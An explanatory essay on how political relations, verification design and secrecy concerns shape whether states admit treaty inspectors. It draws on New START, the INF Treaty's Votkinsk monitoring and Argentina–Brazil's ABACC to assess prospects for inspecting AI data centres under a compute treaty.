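# How relations between states limit treaty inspections, and what this means for regulating AI computing power

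## What an international inspection is and why it needs consent

An international inspection is a visit by officials of another state, or of an international organisation, to a site controlled by the state they are checking. Inspectors have counted warheads at missile bases, put seals on nuclear material and taken samples at chemical plants to find out whether governments were keeping their promises. Some researchers now propose similar visits for compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. No treaty provides for such visits yet, so most of the evidence on how they would work comes from weapons inspections.

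Suppose such a treaty existed, and a compute regulator (the national or international body that sets or enforces rules on who may have or use large amounts of compute) suspected a data centre abroad of running more chips than the treaty allows. At home, a regulator could ask a court for a warrant and have the police enforce it, but it cannot do this abroad. Without using force, inspectors can enter only if the government that controls the site lets them in, and that government may itself be breaking the limit.

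States sometimes let in inspectors from countries they distrust, in some cases for years, and then sometimes stop. The four main explanations are political relations between the states, good design of the checks, the punishment that a refusal would bring, and how much secret information a visit would expose. All four are based on the same account of how inspections work.

### From commitment to response

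An inspection visit is one step in verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitments. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty set out all the steps of verification in one text. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints that text.

Each side first committed to having no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side then declared what it had in a shared database and reported changes through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, an office that handles such messages. Between visits, the two sides monitored each other by national technical means, a state's own ways of watching from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The treaty forbade either side to interfere with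 the other's monitoring or to use concealment that would defeat it, though it allowed ordinary cover at missile bases.

Inspectors checked the declarations on site. At missile, submarine and air bases, they compared the declared number of warheads with what they found. At other listed facilities, they checked weapons that were not deployed and confirmed that the other side had converted or destroyed the weapons it had reported as eliminated.

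New START appointed no judge to decide whether a party had violated the treaty. Each government decided for itself what its inspectors' reports meant, and could raise doubts in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where both sides were represented. The treaty itself provided for talks and, as a last resort, withdrawal in response to a violation. Enforcement, meaning what other parties do or threaten to do after they find a violation or are refused access, had to come from outside the treaty.

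A compute treaty would need a similar sequence of steps: a cap on chips or their use, a register of data centres and their contents, outside monitoring of construction and power supply, and visits to check the register against the hardware on site. Inspecting a suspected data centre that nobody had declared would be harder. New START's inspectors could visit only sites that the other side had declared at some point. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has wider rights in states that have accepted an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that in these states the agency can name a location outside the declared sites for inspection, with at least 24 hours' notice.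 Certain inspections at declared facilities require only two hours' notice.

Many arms control agreements have little or no oversight. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight and found that nearly 40% had none. New START, which had extensive oversight, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

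### What the inspected state has to do

Even where a treaty grants a right of access, inspectors depend on the inspected state's own officials to make that access possible in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* is unusually explicit about this, and parts of it read like a list of travel arrangements.

Preparation for an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention begins months before any visit. The Technical Secretariat, the staff of the organisation that carries out the convention, sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors. A state has 30 days to reject any of them in writing, need not give a reason, and can keep those it rejects off its territory. It must issue the others multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. It also names the airports or border posts where teams may arrive, which must be within 12 hours'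 reach of any site, and supplies a standing diplomatic clearance number for inspection aircraft.

Before a visit, the organisation's head notifies the state of the site, the team and the arrival time, and the state must acknowledge this within an hour. If the team uses its own aircraft, it files a flight plan at least six hours before the last leg, and the state must approve the plan at least three hours before take-off. At the point of entry, local officials may examine the team's equipment and exclude anything not on the approved list. They must then get the team to the site within 12 hours of its arrival. The state also arranges interpreters, transport, lodging and meals, and the organisation pays for them.

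The facility's staff brief the inspectors on site for up to three hours. The state may insist on escorts, so long as they do not slow the work. Inspectors choose which items to look at and may use their own approved equipment. They may not operate the facility, so they must ask its representative to run any process they need to see. They interview staff with the government's representatives in the room.

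The drafters clearly expected states to delay inspections and tried to limit their opportunities to do so. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it can no longer reject members of that team. If a state's rejections leave too few inspectors, the head of the organisation refers the matter to the Executive Council. The annex sets out what visa offices and air traffic authorities must do, but it cannot make them do it. A government that wants to keep inspectors out can refuse openly or deliberately lose the paperwork, which outsiders would find harder to distinguish from incompetence.

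Other regimes depend on the same administrative steps. Under the Additional Protocol, a state has a month to provide visas that last at least a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector it appoints. The New START annex on inspections required each side to clear the other's inspection planes in advance.

### How states give and withdraw consent

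The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound by a treaty. A party is a state that has consented and for which the treaty is in force. LegaCarta's treaty database entry, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, describes the convention as a codification of binding customary law, so these rules also matter for states that have not joined it.

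After signing a treaty, a state often still has to ratify it. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) counts 33 states that had signed the Arms Trade Treaty but not ratified it, though it notes that current United Nations records give 25. The paper found no statistically significant relationship between a treaty's verification mechanisms and how many states signed without ratifying. If anything, treaties with more mechanisms had slightly fewer such states. The measure leaves out states that never signed because they objected to the inspections, so it cannot settle whether inspections deter states.

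Consent can also be invalid. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state was made to conclude it by a threat or use of force that violates the United Nations Charter. The article does not mention sanctions or loss of trade, which leaves considerable room for economic pressure.

A government may also be more open than a treaty requires. New START allowed each side to send extra, voluntary notifications if it thought they would raise confidence. Such measures are easy to start because they need no ratification, and a state can end them without breaking any obligation. Similarly, the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran chose a political agreement to avoid a ratification vote in the US Senate, as Sánchez García and colleagues point out.

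The simplest way for a state to end inspectors' access is to withdraw from the treaty. A state may withdraw on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must then give twelve months' notice. Under New START, either side could withdraw three months after giving notice that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and each side judged for itself whether this had happened.

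Suspending a treaty temporarily stops its obligations without ending the treaty. The treaty may provide for suspension, or the parties can agree to it. A state that wants to keep the treaty's limits but refuse inspections has a weak legal case, because a right to suspend covers the whole treaty unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise.

The main exception is that a party may suspend all or part of a treaty after another party's material breach. A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Shutting out every inspector would probably be a material breach of a treaty that depends on inspections, though refusing one inspector a visa would hardly count. In a bilateral treaty, the injured party may then suspend or end the treaty. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do so by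 unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, and any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position.

None of this gets inspectors into the data centre. Suspension for breach frees the injured state from its own duties, including the duty to admit the other side's inspectors, so the legal response to one state refusing inspections may be that the other refuses them too.

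A party that invokes a breach or another of the convention's grounds for ending or suspending a treaty must notify the other parties and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. Breaking off diplomatic relations leaves treaty obligations standing unless the treaty cannot operate without those relations. A party can plead a fundamental change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, the parties did not foresee the change, and the change radically transforms what the party still has to do. A right to inspect can therefore legally survive a breakdown in relations, though the host state may still refuse to let the inspectors' plane in.

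### Treaty relationships and two kinds of trust

Relations between states affect whether a right to inspect leads to an actual visit. The relations that matter here are the treaty relationship, meaning only the working relations that carry a treaty. "Good relations" is too loose a term to test, because two governments can be rivals in nearly everything else and still run a treaty well. An outsider can look for signs of a treaty relationship by checking whether the parties' representatives meet when the treaty says they should, whether notifications arrive, whether visits take place, whether the parties take disputes to the treaty's commission, and whether they refrain from threatening each other over the treaty.

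Using these signs to explain why inspections stopped can be circular, because visits are themselves part of the treaty relationship. Anyone who argues that inspections stopped because the relationship broke down needs to point to something else that went wrong first, such as cancelled meetings or threats.

One kind of trust is trust in compliance, the belief that the other side will keep to the agreed limits. A lack of it is a reason to have inspections, and successful inspections can raise that trust. New START's inspectors looked at the warheads on individual missiles because neither government would take the other's declared numbers on faith.

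Trust in restraint is the belief that the other side will not use its access, or what it learns, to do harm. American law on IAEA visits shows how little of this trust a state may have, even towards an organisation it helped to create. Under the US Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* (2015), nationals of countries that the Secretary of State lists as supporting terrorism may not enter the United States to inspect under the Additional Protocol, and government personnel must accompany inspectors at all times. The President must also have vulnerability and counterintelligence assessments carried out at least every five years. These rules guard against what inspectors might take away, and would make sense even if every American declaration were accurate.

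A state that is complying with a treaty may still have good reason to keep inspectors out. More intrusive inspections can make up for a lack of trust in the state's compliance, but they require the state to place more trust in the restraint of the inspecting side.

### Who does the inspecting

How much a state must rely on inspectors' restraint depends partly on who the inspectors are. The best available count of who carries out inspections comes from a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* says the database covers arms control agreements since 1817. Several teams analysed it at a two-day research sprint in April 2026. They worked quickly, but their main figures agree with each other.

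The part of the database on inspectors holds 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari) counts 33 treaties behind these mechanisms, while *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) counts 31. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) also uses 31 agreements. None of the papers explains the difference, but it does not affect the percentages here, which are shares of mechanisms.

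In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). Leklem and Maheshwari give the example of the thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Among the 38 mechanisms in treaties with more members, Chennery and colleagues found that the parties inspect each other in 53%, a body created by the treaty does it in 26%, and an existing outside body does it in 21%. Larger treaties use these bodies more often because a hundred states would need thousands of separate arrangements to inspect each other, and because a neutral inspectorate's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

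Institutional inspectors carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only 21% of all mechanisms. A party demands a challenge inspection at short notice because it suspects another party. States have seldom demanded one. Institutional inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, whereas states that inspect each other get a closer look at particular items.

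Monitoring from a distance also differs between bilateral treaties and institutions. All 10 clauses that forbid interference with national technical means are in bilateral treaties, and so are all 7 bans on concealment. Institutions use remote monitoring, with cameras, seals and sensors that send data back, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

These figures describe what treaties provide for, and some of the mechanisms may never have been used. They also come from a small number of negotiations, since each treaty supplies about three mechanisms on average. Miars and colleagues scored treaties from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, using weights they chose themselves. The top three were all between Washington and Moscow: START I at 59, New START at 57, and the 1987 treaty that provided for the Votkinsk visits at 54. Treaties between two rivals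 of similar strength, both of which had something to show and to fear, may not be a good model for a compute treaty with many members and very unequal holdings of chips.

### Why compute is a candidate, and why it is harder than weapons

Some features of compute make inspection easier. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, unlike the software that runs on them. A handful of companies design the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, so a regulator could start its records at the factory. The largest AI systems also need big sites, whose heavy power supply and cooling are hard to hide from satellites. Leklem and Maheshwari expect states to do some of the monitoring of power use and chip movements with their own national means.

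Even once inside a building, inspectors may struggle to tell whether what they find violates a treaty. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, as the same authors observe, so finding a stock of it is strong evidence of a violation. But a cluster of AI chips may train medical models one month and cyberweapons the next, and to tell which, an inspector has to judge what a system can do. A treaty that only capped the number of chips would avoid part of this problem, but it would limit the medical models too.

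The rules would also become outdated quickly. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, but Leklem and Maheshwari estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Hiring would be difficult too. They estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Inspecting data centres could also expose trade secrets. Many large data centres belong to private companies, and the machines an inspector would want to examine hold those companies' models and their customers' data. A rival could copy some of this and use it at once, which it could not do with a warhead count. A government asked to open such a site would therefore have to consider trust in restraint even if the chips inside were exactly as declared.

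## The view that inspections follow political relations

On one view, governments let foreign inspectors into data centres, missile bases or uranium plants when political relations are good enough and shut them out when relations fail, and the wording of the treaty makes little difference. A regulator who believed this would put less effort into inspection clauses and more into diplomacy.

### Gray's paradox

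The best-known argument for this view concerns arms control in general. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that states can achieve arms control when they need it least but not when they need it most. He called this the arms control paradox.

This view rests on four premises. States build weapons because they are in political conflict. The more motivated two states are to fight, the less interest they have in limits that would seriously constrain them. Talks about weapons do not end the conflict, because its roots lie in history and national ambition. When the conflict ends for other reasons, the former enemies can easily agree on limits but no longer have much use for them. The hostility that makes states want arms control is therefore also "the very reason why arms control must fail", in a passage that *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm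 Control* (Payne, 2020) quotes. Gray concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant".

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France. Trachtenberg argues that it does need them with Russia and China but cannot get any worth having. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, applies the argument to a century of treaties, and attributes the INF Treaty of 1987, which sent the American inspectors to Votkinsk, to the change in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev. Payne, Trachtenberg and Dodge all write for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that Payne co-founded, so their agreement is unsurprising. Support from Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, counts for more. Payne notes that Brown also thought political relations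 had driven the success or failure of arms control much more than the other way around.

Gray's argument seems to apply even more strongly to inspections. A government that expects the other side to cheat wants more access, but the other side will offer less if it expects the inspectors to identify targets for a future attack.

But this argument holds only if hostility destroys trust in compliance and trust in restraint together. When trust in compliance is low but trust in restraint is adequate, inspections are both useful and possible. Gray's choice between "impossible" and "unimportant" omits this case.

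### Willingness to make a deal

Russia's suspension of New START in February 2023 looks like a clear example of politics overriding a treaty. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos 2023) quotes the Russian arms control researcher Andrey Baklitskiy, who wrote that the treaty "is suspended because relations are bad, it's a political decision". He added that whatever had insulated arms control from the wider US-Russian relationship was gone.

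Russian officials gave much the same explanation. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that arms control had become "a hostage" to the decline in relations, according to The Moscow Times (2023). In April, he told the state outlet Sputnik (2023) that the treaty was doomed unless Washington changed its "deeply hostile course". The foreign ministry cited the treaty's preamble, which speaks of relations based on mutual trust and cooperation, in a statement reprinted in Seawaves' *Russia Suspends START Treaty*. The ministry's argument was stronger politically than legally, because bad relations alone are not a ground for suspension under the Vienna Convention.

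These officials had an obvious interest in blaming American hostility. Heather Williams, another researcher Bugos quotes, thought Russia had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage to end American support for Ukraine. If so, Russia withheld access partly because Washington valued it, and not only because relations were bad.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues more generally that political relations come first. Negotiators can spend years working out how a state might prove compliance without exposing itself to espionage, but this work matters only if both sides are open to a deal in principle, and Weisiger did not think they were. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, Weisiger describes a trade-off in which both sides would gain from a deal, mainly by avoiding losses from competition and war, but each also wants the best terms on the issues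 that divide them. A government that seems eager for arms control invites the other side to demand political concessions in return, such as over Ukraine.

This is compatible with Gray's conclusion about the present, but the reasoning is different. For Weisiger, agreement depends on how bad each side thinks it would be to have none, and that can change while the two sides remain enemies. The Cold War powers did not fully appreciate the danger of nuclear war until the Cuban Missile Crisis. A serious accident with an AI system might similarly make rivals willing to open data centres to inspectors without improving their opinion of each other. But fear does not reliably lead to agreement. Weisiger doubts that later near misses, such as the 1983 scare over the Able Archer military exercise, did much to change governments' minds.

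### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil moved from rivalry to inspecting each other's nuclear plants in little more than a decade. In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) use declassified documents and a 2012 conference of former officials to reconstruct how this happened.

In the late 1970s, military governments ran both Argentina and Brazil, and each had contingency plans for war with the other. Both were secretly working on uranium enrichment, which can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs, outside international safeguards. They had quarrelled since 1967 over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil was building with Paraguay on the Paraná River just upstream of Argentina. In August 1977, Paul Findley, a US congressman, proposed that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Argentina was interested, but Brazil's foreign ministry immediately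 rejected the idea.

The two governments settled the dam dispute in 1979. The next year João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935, and the two countries signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant it had kept secret. Argentina's president had told Figueiredo beforehand in a personal letter. A diplomat at the Brazilian embassy studied the plant's energy supply and concluded that it lacked the power to enrich on a significant scale. Analysts could similarly estimate a data centre's capacity from its power supply, without going inside.

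Raúl Alfonsín, Argentina's new civilian president, proposed mutual safeguards in 1985. Brazil, which was returning to civilian rule under José Sarney, rejected the proposal but agreed to set up a working group. That November the presidents met near the Itaipu dam, and Alfonsín offered to visit the dam immediately, signalling that the old quarrel was over. Some suspicion remained. A month earlier, Brazilian military planes had twice left their routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

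In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that Brazil's air force had drilled shafts at Cachimbo for nuclear tests. The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who had been in charge of nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, recalled that relations were so good that Argentina asked for nothing more. Argentina had no right to an inspection, which could have tested the explanation.

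The reciprocal visits began the following year. Sarney went to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, Alfonsín went to Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney saw Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November. Experts from both countries also met every 120 days, alternating between Argentina and Brazil, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

In November 1990 two new presidents, Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil, agreed on a common system of nuclear accounting with reciprocal inspections. They also agreed to open talks with the IAEA, according to the Wilson Center. A treaty of 18 July 1991 created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system. The system covers all nuclear material in both countries, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats. ABACC sends inspectors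 from each country to plants in the other. The two states and ABACC then signed an agreement with the IAEA that gave the international agency its own part in the checks.

### Did trust or inspection come first?

The order of events suggests that better relations came first. The dam settlement had nothing to do with access to nuclear plants, and it came eleven years before Brazil accepted inspections. Mallea and colleagues broadly agree with the political scientist Jacques Hymans that the inspection regime was "more a symptom than a cause" of growing trust. They warn that the former officials tended to remember the process as smoother than the documents show. One of the editors had designed the research to study trust, which may have encouraged an emphasis on it.

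Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* credits the agency itself with creating the trust Argentina and Brazil needed to establish themselves as states without nuclear weapons. This can be true even if better relations came first, because it concerns a later period. Better relations made the presidential visits possible, and the visits and technical meetings made regular inspections easier to accept. The inspections then made it easier to join the global Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Argentina did in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

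The presidential visits probably proved little about compliance, because the hosts decided what to show and the visiting presidents could not measure uranium stocks. But each visit let the host see that a former rival could look around a sensitive plant without doing harm, so any trust that resulted was mainly trust in the visitor's restraint.

Relations alone do not easily explain Brazil's refusal in 1985, because they were already much better than in 1977. Rubens Ricupero, who advised Sarney, pointed to unequal capability. Argentina had announced that it could enrich uranium and Brazil had not, so Brazil's nuclear establishment did not want to freeze Argentina's lead in place. When Brazil announced its own success in 1987, Ricupero recalled, it was "as if we had tied the game". States with fewer advanced chips than their rivals could object to a compute treaty for the same reason.

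Other pressures pushed the two countries together. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015) describes how both wanted to resist American non-proliferation policy and neither could easily afford its nuclear programme. Both civilian presidents also wanted more control over their armed forces. This would fit the political scientist Jane Vaynman's theory that domestic upheaval makes rivals more willing to accept inspections, because it leaves them uncertain about each other.

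It is also unclear how dangerous the rivalry was. Spektor describes two schools of thought. One sees a real risk of a nuclear arms race, and the other sees two suspicious neighbours with a shared grievance against outsiders. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina-Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) takes the second view, concluding that the rivalry was political and never became nuclear. Neither country could enrich uranium on an industrial scale. The inspections came when the two sides had little to fear from each other, so the case does little to refute Gray.

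Even so, the inspections mattered because they also reassured other countries. Findley had proposed them partly to calm suspicions in the United States. Argentina and Brazil also worried that special inspections demanded by other members of Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone could cause conflicts, according to *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018). Through ABACC they could reassure outsiders while relying largely on inspectors they had chosen, and the IAEA's involvement made it harder for them to cover for each other. Friendly states could similarly inspect each other's data centres to reassure a suspicious third state, if that state had some way to check the inspectors' work.

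### Testing the view without circular reasoning

Any theory of this kind has to explain why the most intensive inspections on record were between Washington and Moscow. Defenders of Gray can answer that the treaties came during thaws. The INF Treaty followed Gorbachev's reforms, and START I came in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. Dodge recounts that in 2010, the year of New START, an official American review of nuclear policy declared that the two countries were "no longer adversaries". But if relations were that good, it is hard to see why both sides wanted such detailed checks. A better explanation is that the thaws raised trust in restraint while trust in compliance stayed low.

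The timing of the signatures also does not explain what happened afterwards. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* notes that the two countries implemented the treaty through 2022 despite difficult relations, and takes this as a sign that both saw limits as being in their mutual interest. After Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, the US Congress severely restricted contacts between the two militaries, according to Trachtenberg, but inspections continued until the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020.

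A defender of the theory could reply that relations in those years were still "good enough". That may be true, but if the only evidence is that inspectors got in, the argument is circular, because no event could then count against the theory.

To avoid circular reasoning, relations should be judged on independent evidence from before the decision on access. For Argentina and Brazil, this could include the dam dispute, the frequency of presidential meetings, the volume of trade and the military plans for war. Someone who did not know the inspection record could use this evidence to rate relations year by year, with the threshold for relations "good enough" to allow inspections fixed in advance. The test should also include friendly states that never inspected each other, hostile states that did, and offers that one side refused. Internal documents from the time would be better evidence of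 motive than public statements or later memories.

By this standard the view does fairly well, but it is not a complete explanation. The war in Ukraine is independent evidence that relations had collapsed before Russia suspended New START, so Baklitskiy's judgement is not circular. In South America, the refusal of 1977 and the acceptance of 1990 fit the view, but the refusal of 1985 needs another explanation.

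Some forms of cooperation also survive hostility better than others. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (Dunlap, 2021) finds that nuclear officials made significant progress towards technical cooperation during some of the most acrimonious years of the relationship. In *No Losers*, Perkovich gives the example of India and Pakistan, which exchange lists of their civilian nuclear facilities under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. Perkovich argues that arms control and political relations can improve each other, so rivals can start before they are friends. But sharing a list of facilities requires far less trust in the other side's restraint than allowing a visit does, because no foreign inspector enters the buildings.

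## The view that verification can replace trust

According to Colin Gray's paradox, arms control fails because the parties are hostile. But in 1961, thirty years before Gray's book, Thomas Schelling and his fellow strategist Morton Halperin took for granted that the parties might one day fight each other. They defined arms control as all forms of "military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, and cut the cost of preparing for it. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, calls this the most generally accepted definition.

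On this view, inspections exist because states distrust each other. Two rivals might both gain from limiting a weapon, but each could gain more by cheating in secret, and neither believes the other's promises. Inspections let each side act on what its own people have seen. They only have to reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond, not make it impossible, and more intrusive checks make detection faster and more likely. A government can then sign a treaty with a rival it half expects to cheat.

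### How the INF Treaty got its inspections

The best evidence for this view is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American negotiators had been proposing on-site inspections to Moscow for more than thirty years, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the US inspection agency's official history. Moscow had seldom agreed. One exception was the Stockholm Document of September 1986, which let 35 states send small teams to check each other's large military exercises. The host could not refuse these inspections, but states made only five in 1987.

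When the INF talks opened in 1981, Washington insisted that any agreement be verifiable. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first new American missiles arrived in Europe. Talks resumed in 1985, and at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 the Soviet side agreed in principle to intrusive on-site checks, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). In March 1987, American negotiators proposed inspections at "any time and place". Moscow accepted, to the Americans' surprise, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). In April, Mikhail Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the US secretary of state, more extensive checks than Washington was prepared to accept.

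A substantial part of the Reagan administration did not want an agreement and argued for deliberately unrealistic "anywhere, anytime" inspections, according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2012). The article gives the hypothetical example of Soviet inspectors rummaging through the White House basement. Once Moscow had accepted such inspections, Washington had to consider what it would be like to receive them, and Time soon wrote of Reagan's "retreat on verification".

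American distrust of Soviet promises persisted. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) argued that past Soviet violations made verification perhaps the most critical part of any new treaty. On 10 September, Reagan and his advisers met to discuss the unsettled issues, with verification at the top of the list. Vaynman recounts that they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. The two governments signed the treaty three months later.

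### What the inspectors could do

The treaty provided for five kinds of inspection.

| Inspection | Purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers of missiles and equipment at each site | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | Watch the other side destroy its missiles and launchers | 1988 to 1991 |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site had ended all work on banned missiles | After each site closed |
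| Short-notice | Recheck current and former missile sites | 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, until 2001 |
| Portal monitoring | Check what left one factory in each country | Continuous, for up to 13 years |

Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes the short-notice visits. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the site. The team named it between 4 and 24 hours after landing. Within an hour of hearing the name, the host had to stop missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving the site, and it had nine hours to get the inspectors there. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to search the site. They could look into any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item, and post people at the exits.

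Other rules protected the host, which could check the inspectors' equipment and escort them, much as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only the escorts could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side received a print. Governments, not inspectors, judged compliance, as they later did under New START. The new American inspection agency had a deputy director for counterintelligence, whom the head of the FBI selected. Rules like these let a host rely less on its visitors' restraint, because they limit what a badly behaved visitor could do.

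By the end of May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. American teams had made more than 400 inspections and Soviet teams 230. Early estimates put the American agency at 400 staff and a budget of over $120 million a year.

The final text was much narrower than "any time and place". Inspectors could visit only the 130 Soviet and 31 American sites that the two sides had declared, and satellites and spies had to cover the rest of both countries.

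### The resident inspectors

The portal monitoring addressed a problem that counting could not solve. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had stopped making the banned SS-20 missile but still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar stages, differing in length by only a few centimetres, according to Richter. A railcar leaving the plant might therefore hold a legal missile or an illegal one.

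The American inspectors who lived beside the Votkinsk plant never had the right to enter it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* recounts that they patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter in pairs and watched the gate around the clock. They could weigh, measure and X-ray large cargo, and up to eight times a year they could look inside a missile canister. One inspector, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, said the work called for the attitude that "everything is suspect" and that it was "up to the Soviets to prove otherwise."

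Soviet inspectors had the same rights at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah. They had less to look for, since the plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in June 1987, a year before they arrived. The mission was probably valuable to Moscow largely because it kept Soviet officers in Utah for as long as American officers were at Votkinsk. The American agency made equal treatment of the two teams a guiding principle. The first Soviet team delayed starting work until 5 July to avoid disturbing the Independence Day holiday.

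The worst dispute concerned CargoScan, the American X-ray machine for railcars leaving Votkinsk. It was behind schedule, and Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, cited the delay as an example of why peace was not verifiable, according to The Moscow Times (2015). When the machine was nearly ready, Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures, how the two sides would operate it and the storage of its data on magnetic tape. They then refused to let the Americans scan three railcars that held missile stages. Secretary of State James Baker complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both governments settled the matter in five days of meetings at Votkinsk.

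The objection to the tapes is consistent with a host's worry that the images would reveal details of a missile it was entitled to build. The Americans had a clear treaty right to scan the cargo, but exercising it still took a minister's complaint and a delegation. Both governments wanted to end the dispute. With less goodwill, the same technical objections could have kept CargoScan switched off for years.

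### How the treaty ended

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, as its text provided. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. The INF Treaty's ban on missiles had no end date, but the two sides' working relationship under it faded. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues noted in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2012) that the treaty's commission for handling disputes had not met for nine years.

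The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range that the treaty banned. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

Supporters of verification can point out that the treaty failed only after the inspections had stopped. From 2001 each side relied on intelligence, which it could not easily show to the other or to the public. But longer inspection rights might not have saved the treaty, because inspections covered only listed sites and Russia could have kept a new missile elsewhere.

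### Tense times and calm times

If inspections can stand in for trust, rivals should be able to reach agreements when relations are bad. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, an essay on the website War on the Rocks, argue that rivals have done so. They cite the INF Treaty as an agreement from a tense period, and the SALT I accords of 1972 and the Moscow Treaty of 2002 as products of calmer ones. Some of the confidence-building agreements between India and Pakistan also date from relatively calm periods. Talks often last for years, through changes of leader and mood, so waiting for the right moment makes little sense. In their view, a state needs to judge that its rival also sees a benefit in the deal, but it does not need to trust the rival to comply.

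Their evidence on cheating is stronger. The Soviet Union had broken the SALT II agreement by developing the SS-25 and encrypting missile test data, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Many Americans wanted to settle these violations before signing anything new. But the United States agreed to the INF Treaty and its inspections while it believed the Soviet Union was still breaking other treaties. The two sides did not resolve the violations until 1989.

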